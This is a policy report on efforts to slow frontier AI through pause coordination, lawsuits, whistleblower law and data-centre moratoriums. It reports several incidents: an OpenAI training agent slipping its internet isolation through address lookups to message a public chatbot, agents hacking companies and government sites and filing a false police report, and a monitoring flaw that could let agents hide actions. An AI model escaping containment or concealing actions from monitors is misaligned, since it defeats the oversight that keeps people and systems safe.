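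OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but it has had little visible effect on the White House. In a 4 September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate. Amodei called for a slowdown later that month. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins" and called the campaign against AI a "sick conspiracy", according to The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*.

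Some of Trump's senior aides wanted more scrutiny of AI. But Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator by speaking to him about it, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Musk had publicly supported Amodei's call, so an executive's endorsement of slowing down is a poor guide to how they will lobby. In September, the White House agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is the closest result to what the signatories wanted, but there is no evidence that their letter led to it.

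Some current employees of AI companies have gone further and endorsed the permanent federal ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who had also signed "Pacing the Frontier" and was not speaking for the company, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. These statements make it harder to dismiss the bill's supporters as ignorant of the technology, though the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress.

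### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who reveals a danger against the company's wishes takes a bigger risk than one who signs a letter alongside the chief executive. Belfield pointed out that non-disclosure agreements could keep technology workers quiet even after they left. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms that could have taken away shares former staff had already earned if they criticised the company.

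American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that somebody has broken the law. Building an AI system that may escape control is not itself illegal, so a researcher could be right about the danger and still have no protection. California partly closed this gap in January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. The act bars developers from punishing staff who handle safety risks for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act doesn't protect engineers with other duties or anyone who goes to a newspaper.

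In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect AI workers who report dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. The European Union's whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. The political climate may matter as much as the law. In his September post against a slowdown, Trump told "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

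### Boycotts

QuitGPT, the best-known boycott of an AI company, had little to do with uncontrolled AI. Its organisers began urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions in early 2026, after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave millions of dollars to a group supporting Trump. The campaign grew when OpenAI agreed in late February to supply the Pentagon. In early March the organisers claimed more than 1.5 million participants, but that figure included people who had only signed up on the campaign's website or shared its message.

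The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day. This is a poor measure of lost revenue, because people can delete the app and keep paying, or return a week later. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even if every participant had left for good, it would have lost well under 1% of them. Anthropic's Claude meanwhile rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps, but moving a subscription from OpenAI to Anthropic does nothing to stop frontier AI.

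Belfield argued that companies selling to the public, such as Google, are more exposed to this pressure than those that depend on a few large clients, such as Palantir. Anthropic is closer to Palantir. In 2025 most of its revenue came from businesses that build its models into their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). One such customer can be worth thousands of individual subscribers. But a business that gave up the best model would have to rework its product while its competitors did not. It has less reason to leave than to demand that the models it already uses don't break into other people's systems, and a developer could meet that demand while training its next model.

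### The conditional pause as a coordination problem

Executives who worry about AI usually say they can't stop because their rivals won't. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two developers in the earlier hypothetical case, are now equally advanced, and each must decide whether to pause. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for them, with Alder's score first.

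| | Birch pauses | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch pauses, Alder scores 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If Birch continues, Alder scores 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Alder does better to continue either way, and so does Birch. They therefore both continue and score 1 each, when they would have scored 3 each if both had paused.

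A conditional pause is meant to rule out the two outcomes in which one company stops alone. But once both companies have promised to pause, each could gain by continuing in secret. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, and the other company then resumes work so that both score 1, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* on average, or 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the promise is worth 3, which is more than this if *p* is above one third, so fairly poor inspections would be enough. But if secretly winning the race were worth 30 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 93% of cheating.

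The temptation to cheat also depends on how dangerous executives think AI is. If they believe their own warnings, racing ahead alone might be worth only 2 to them, because a catastrophe would harm the winner too. Each company would then prefer to pause if it was confident enough that the other would too.

Hassabis answered "I think so" to a question about a collective pause, which is still the clearest agreement from the head of a major developer. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, provided the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. Altman said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".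 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support. But Amodei still opposes a halt, and in November called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The executives have agreed that they should slow down together, but the protesters want them to promise to stop together.

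Amodei also wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, replied that companies should "stop pretending" they need permission or an exemption. Sacks is right that a company can legally slow down by itself, but it would then get the 0 in the table.

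A workable agreement also needs a trigger and a way to check on its members. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would use test results as the trigger. If one developer's model showed dangerous abilities, the others would pause similar work too. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a laboratory should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. To allow checks, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

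### Anthropic's six-week delay

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. By early September, Anthropic had also slowed some of its work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) at the time that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said that the delay was not a response to any incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January. He called six weeks "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of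 one another.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The company has suspended general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It continues its other research and still sells existing models.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The company had already told investors in October to expect a delay of "more than a month", and it released two new models ten days before its shares began trading. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the pause was simply a natural gap between training runs.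 Another expected someone to blow the whistle if it was a sham. That seems plausible, although a whistleblower would have to rely on the same patchy legal protection.

Even a genuine delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants the United States and China to agree on a pause. If the estimate is right, each day without pre-training postpones those capabilities by one to two hours.

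The figure comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain how they estimate when AI will automate coding. Their preferred method starts from "uplift", or how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They subtract one, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend. For example, if engineers now worked 1.5 times as fast, the remainder would be 0.5, and three doublings would take them to 2, 3 and then 5 times their unaided speed. The forecasters can then add a policy to the model and see how much it delays each milestone.

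The model estimates that a six-week pause causes an overall delay of only a few days, mainly because the pause holds up one training run while the rest of the research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep testing better algorithms, so the run that starts in January may well be more efficient than the one planned for November. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The exact estimate deserves little confidence because the model extrapolates to conditions nobody has seen, but the reason the estimate is small is sound.

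The 14-day wait does better in the same model, provided Anthropic maintains it as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the model and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would provide nearly that much time.

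A short delay can still be useful because of the work a company does during it. Anthropic moved staff to safety and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Such security work is most useful before a stronger model exists, because nobody can recall stolen weights. The delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

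Lifland, who wants a much longer halt, also thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice. To hold a model back from one kind of research, Anthropic has to decide which projects count as safety work, who may use the model in the meantime, and how to detect violations. Legislators would face the same questions if they adopted the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants to require of every frontier developer.

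## Lawsuits that ask a court to halt development

A judge can order a company to stop, which protesters and employees cannot do. But judges act only when somebody sues, and the person suing needs standing, meaning the right to bring the case. They must then prove that the company is breaking or about to break a specific law, and persuade the judge to issue an injunction rather than award money. After that, someone has to check that the company obeys. Between September and November 2026, nine states and four nonprofit groups asked courts to restrict the development of new AI models. No court appears to have granted any of these requests by early December.

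### Harm that has not happened yet

Federal courts are strict about standing in cases about future harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". In an earlier case, two men sued the American government in 2008 over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that they feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear did not give them standing. It added that the American government did not control the collider.

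State courts set their own rules on who can sue. A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but the state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice it objects to. A year later, the US Supreme Court was much less willing to accept such spending as grounds to sue in federal court. A campaign group therefore has good reason to sue in a Californian court. State attorneys general are in an even stronger position, because they can usually enforce consumer law without having suffered any injury.

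Trials take years, so a plaintiff who wants to stop a company from training a model next spring needs a preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial is over. In federal court, under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. California state courts weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and strength on one point can make up for some weakness on the other.

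The federal judge Richard Posner expressed this kind of weighing as a formula in 1986. A judge should grant the injunction if

P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, H<sub>p</sub> is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and H<sub>d</sub> is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Suppose a freeze would cost AI developers $100 billion before trial and the plaintiffs have a 10% chance of winning. The judge should then freeze development if refusing would do more than $900 billion of harm. A 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion comes to $1 trillion on average, so a weak case about a remote danger would succeed.

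Many people who fear extinction from AI argue, roughly, that a large enough harm justifies halting development even if the harm is unlikely. Courts mostly don't reason this way. *Winter* requires irreparable harm to be likely, not just possible. Otherwise, anyone who could describe a large enough disaster would be entitled to an injunction.

Judges sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close a hazardous-waste landfill at Wilsonville and dig up the waste. Experts had explained how the ground under the landfill, which sat above an old coal mine, would sink and let the chemicals escape. To use this precedent, plaintiffs in an AI case would need a similarly specific account of how a company's next model would escape and do damage, and experts disagree about that far more than about landfills.

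In 1984, the activist Jeremy Rifkin persuaded a federal judge to block the University of California's plan to release genetically engineered bacteria outdoors. Rifkin only had to show that a federal agency had approved the experiment without properly studying its environmental effects, which was easier than proving that the bacteria were dangerous. The university's researchers finally released them in 1987. No federal agency has to approve an AI training run, so opponents of AI have no similar approval to challenge.

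A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction in California normally also has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. Judges have some discretion over the amount, but Anthropic alone spent about $20 million a day on computing in 2025, so a bond for a freeze of the whole industry could easily be more than a nonprofit can raise. Judges need not require a bond from a state government.

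### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

The case filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026 is the most ambitious so far, because it targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division together. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's online safety; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The order would also forbid work on recursive self-improvement without human oversight, as Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports. Existing versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would stay on sale, so the order would freeze these companies' AI at about its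 present level.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and plaintiffs don't have to be competitors to sue under it. They can use it to enforce many other laws, and a judge can restrain a company that merely "proposes" to break one, which helps in a case about models that don't exist yet. The four groups say that AI's harms have forced them to divert resources from other planned work, which is presumably how they hope to establish standing.

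A coalition of nonprofits argues that AI companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of many people. Its lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. In Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Platkin says that companies cause a nuisance by "knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk".

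Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond traditional targets such as polluters and people who block roads. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million award against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, ruling that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a legal product. New Mexico has had more success against Meta. A jury there found 75,000 violations of state law, worth $375 million at $5,000 each, and in August 2026 the state won a further $567 million to remedy a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. But New Mexico sued over harm to children that had already occurred, and it won money rather than an end to Meta's business.

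Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. According to CBS News, they quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". A 2023 complaint against OpenAI that sought a temporary freeze quoted the same remark, Courthouse News reported. A Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI in 2025 also quoted it in the Scientific American article *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, but admitted that Altman had probably been joking.

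A company's own statements are usually admissible against it, and these make it hard for the defendants to plead ignorance. They are much weaker evidence that a disaster is likely. Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, for example, has no date and isn't specific to Anthropic's next model. If candid warnings lead to lawsuits, executives will probably also give fewer of them.

The plaintiffs have better evidence in the harm AI agents have already done, including hacking companies, getting into government databases and submitting a false police report. But a judge could respond with a much narrower order, such as one requiring better-sealed test environments and outside monitoring. To justify a freeze, the plaintiffs need to use both the predictions and the incidents to show that nothing less would work.

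Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Defendants in California generally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the companies' formal replies may not come before mid-December.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. The state's ten claims include negligence, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. Prosecutors had been reviewing the chatbot's conversations with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI told Engadget that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime (*Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*).

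OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one claim depended on a federal law about children's privacy. Florida called the move "preposterous" and an attempt at delay. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported that the federal judge had still not decided where the case belonged. The case was back in state court in Highlands County by 28 September, when Uthmeier filed for a temporary injunction. The two sides had spent much of the summer arguing over which court should hear it.

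In his motion, Uthmeier asks the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and third-party approval. He also wants the company to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and claiming that it is safe, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The restriction on new models, unlike the one on minors, is not limited to Florida.

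Florida is trying to avoid the problem of future harm. Its consumer-protection statute expressly allows injunctions. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing such a statute needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, without separate proof of irreparable harm. Even if the judge accepts this argument, the remedy has to fit the wrong. A court can order a company that advertises a chatbot misleadingly to change its advertising, but a ban on training the next model would go far beyond correcting that wrong.

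The motion describes how OpenAI's agents disrupted RubyGems, a service for software developers, in May, and how another agent got into an Australian government website in June. OpenAI did not learn of the Australian breach until August, and did not tell the government until 10 September. Uthmeier also quotes Paul Christiano, the newest member of OpenAI's board, who wrote that the company was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Uthmeier added that because Altman had called for the industry to slow down, OpenAI had in effect "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

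OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with Florida on policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The reply serves OpenAI's interests, but an order against OpenAI alone would leave Anthropic and Google free to overtake it. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* lists Arizona, which has a Democratic attorney general, and seven states with Republican ones: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. Most of their demands concern young users, but they also want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are aligned with human values, according to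 Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Nobody knows how to guarantee that, so the condition would effectively ban OpenAI from developing such models if a judge applied it literally.

Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for younger users. There appears to have been no ruling in the eight cases by 4 December, when the lawyers Taylor, Friedman and Matelis described them in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026) as an attempt to act without waiting for federal rules.

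### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI also responded to Florida by pointing out that it had already paused training of its most capable models. The pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run that was supposed to be cut off from the live internet used the system that looks up web addresses to send messages to a public chatbot. It sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions. The run did not shut down automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as pausing all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of those models.

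This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In the earlier, narrower pause, the company spent two weeks without reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, on models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer but continued smaller ones. OpenAI stressed in *pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

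The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after Florida filed its motion, and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they used.

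Later events make Florida's demand for outside approval look more reasonable. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. The company had also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. American courts are wary of dismissing a case just because the defendant has voluntarily stopped the disputed conduct, since it could start again.

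### How the companies can defend themselves

A lawsuit can fail without the court deciding its main accusation. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business before trial. The case went to trial in 2026, and Musk lost in May because he had sued too late, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

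A time limit is less of a threat to a suit about models that companies have not yet trained. Musk's case was also of some use to others because it made internal evidence public. Florida relies on the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and on testimony by Tasha McCauley, a former board member, about a "toxic culture of lying".

Free speech is another likely defence. Companies can argue that software and chatbots' answers are protected speech, and that banning them in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely permit. The plaintiffs' best reply is that they object to dangerous conduct, such as break-ins, not to any message. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but that decision does not bind other courts. OpenAI may also claim the immunity that websites have for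 what their users post. Courts have yet to settle whether this immunity applies when the company's own system writes the words, as theinnovationattorney notes in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

In the Hawaii case, OpenAI argued that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. The plaintiff replied that neither had done anything to regulate it. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), when states tried to use federal nuisance law to limit power companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, which the Court thought better equipped for it than judges. Congress has given no agency comparable power over AI training, so the precedent helps AI companies less than it first appears to. National security may be a better argument for them. In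 *Winter*, the Supreme Court sided with the Navy in a dispute over sonar training that harmed whales, deferring to officers who said the training was vital. Judges might well defer to officials who said that staying ahead of China in AI was vital.

Judges also worry about deciding matters they don't understand. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a sprawling complaint against OpenAI, with permission to amend it, and reminded the plaintiffs that they were in a court of law, not a town hall meeting. An injunction must be clear enough for the defendant to know what it forbids. A ban on more capable models could be unclear, because a new model might write better code than the old one but be worse at chemistry. A judge could appoint specialists to decide, as happened after the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, when a three-person technical committee monitored the company's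 compliance. Florida's proposal similarly depends on a third party to approve new models, but WLRN's summary of the motion does not identify that party.

### How far an order would reach

An injunction binds a company rather than a place, so a Californian company could not necessarily escape one by training its models in Texas. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California, so a San Francisco judge has a firm basis for authority over them. SpaceX is based in Texas and could argue that California's consumer law does not govern a data centre in Tennessee.

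Florida has a weaker claim to control what OpenAI does elsewhere. The Florida Attorney General argues that the court has authority over OpenAI because the company distributes ChatGPT in the state. An order that only barred OpenAI from offering a new model to Floridians would be easier to defend legally, but the company could still train the model and sell it everywhere else.

Even the broadest order the nonprofits could win would not apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba, to American developers outside the case such as Microsoft, or to the US military. It would cover the five leading American developers at once, which is considerably better than stopping one of them, but it would delay development only by roughly the time others need to catch up.

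The penalties for disobeying an injunction are small. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $6,000 for each deliberate violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A full year of violations would cost a company up to $2.19 million, less than Anthropic spent on computing in an average three hours of 2025. The judge could also punish contempt with up to five days in jail for each act. A company with public shareholders would probably obey anyway, because its directors and investors would not want to be caught defying a court.

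An AI company ordered to halt development would probably try to get rid of the order by legal means. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors, in a case the state had brought partly under the Unfair Competition Law. An appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, then upheld it in October. Two weeks later Californians voted for Proposition 22, which exempted the companies from the rule they had broken. Uber, Lyft and similar firms had spent about $200 million on the campaign.

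## Blocking data centres and limiting computing power

Training a frontier model requires chips, a data centre and a great deal of electricity. People who want to limit AI therefore try to control computing power more often than any other input. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives the usual reasons: officials can detect compute, measure it and deny access to it, and a few companies control the supply. Algorithms are much harder to control because a researcher can memorise one and take it to a rival.

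Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest data centres need about as much electricity as a city. National governments can restrict who buys the chips, and local governments, even in small towns, can refuse to allow a data centre.

### Local refusal and the November 2026 votes

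A data centre developer generally needs suitably zoned land, a connection to the power grid, and environmental permits, for example for backup generators. Lacking any one of these can stop the project. Residents usually start by lobbying the town council. Where the law allows it, they can also collect signatures for a ballot measure that imposes their own restriction or overturns a council approval.

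On 3 November 2026, American voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to the election tracker Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 restrictions, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, published the next morning, listed 45 measures and 33 restrictions passed, based on another tracker's incomplete results. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 votes for limits out of 47 in the year up to 13 November.

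Nine of the 40 ballot measures decided on 3 November were non-binding. Many of the binding ones apply only to large sites, typically those that would draw more than 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). State law also often protects developers who already have approvals. Ohio voted on more measures than any other state, but projects there that have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

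Most of this opposition had little to do with fear of uncontrolled AI. Ohioans told WVXU that they worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. Keith Durkin, whose university polled the state in October, said in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that concern about bills and the power grid was equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas. Senator Bernie Sanders mentioned a threat to "humanity's future" when he called for a national moratorium after the vote, but he listed it after the environment and jobs.

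The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, wants Congress to make data centres of 100 megawatts or more pay the full extra cost of their electricity, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* (2026). Such a law would address the most common complaint about data centres but would not prevent any training runs.

### Moratoriums in the states and in Congress

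In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops new permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, but exempts applications already deemed complete, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The order had little effect on the industry because the largest data centres had mostly gone elsewhere, according to AP's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Maine nearly adopted a moratorium first, but its governor vetoed the bill because it would have blocked a project in a town that was struggling after its mill closed.

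Texas matters far more because nearly 30% of the American data centre capacity due to open in 2028 is there, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026). On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's grid until they had audited the projects' use of power and water. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres, Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported.

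Abbott's order did not cover data centres that generate their own power or those outside the main Texan grid, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. The state's agriculture commissioner called the order "all hat and no cattle". In September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres, according to Lacalle (2026) in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, an opinion piece against such measures. The permit halt could be harder to avoid, since a site with its own gas turbines needs an air pollution permit. Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a full moratorium and takes office on 19 January.

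The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders introduced in the Senate in March 2026 and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in the House in June, would go much further. According to Heffernan, who opposes the bill, it would ban building or upgrading any AI data centre above 20 megawatts until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products, spread the gains from AI to workers and give each community a veto over local sites. Congress might take many years to agree on such laws, so the bill comes close to a permanent freeze. It would also forbid exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws, to stop companies from moving their chips there.

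Leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium on 17 November, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Their party will control both chambers from January, but President Trump strongly supports data centres and would presumably veto a moratorium bill. The Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

### How much building has stopped or moved

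Two firms that track data centre cancellations differ by a factor of two on the value of projects cancelled in the third quarter of 2026. Relae counted 16 projects, worth $64 billion, that local opposition stopped that quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) puts the value for the same quarter at about $130 billion, half of its total for the year to the end of September. Heatmap News thinks even this is probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost.

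Large technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. A loss of $260 billion looks serious beside that figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because developers would have spent the money for cancelled projects over several years.

SemiAnalysis audited the projects one by one and found a much smaller effect. More than 300 local moratoriums were in force in areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres, but they were likely to delay only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to open across the country in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most moratoriums covered the wrong site or the wrong permit, or came at the wrong time. The audit predates the November votes and leaves out Texas's halt to environmental permits, so the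 effect is probably larger now.

Both findings can be right because Heatmap News counts failed proposals, which often fail early, and developers propose far more sites than they will build, judging by the 474 gigawatts of requests in Texas. A company that loses one of five possible sites may be delayed by only a few months.

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the cancelled capacity moved elsewhere, but *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) gives some examples. In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against a data centre on city land. In June the federal government approved one on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. West Virginia has exempted certain large data centres from local zoning and noise rules, so towns there cannot use those rules to block them. Democrats have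 responded with bills to keep data centres off federal land (American Journal News, *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*, 2026).

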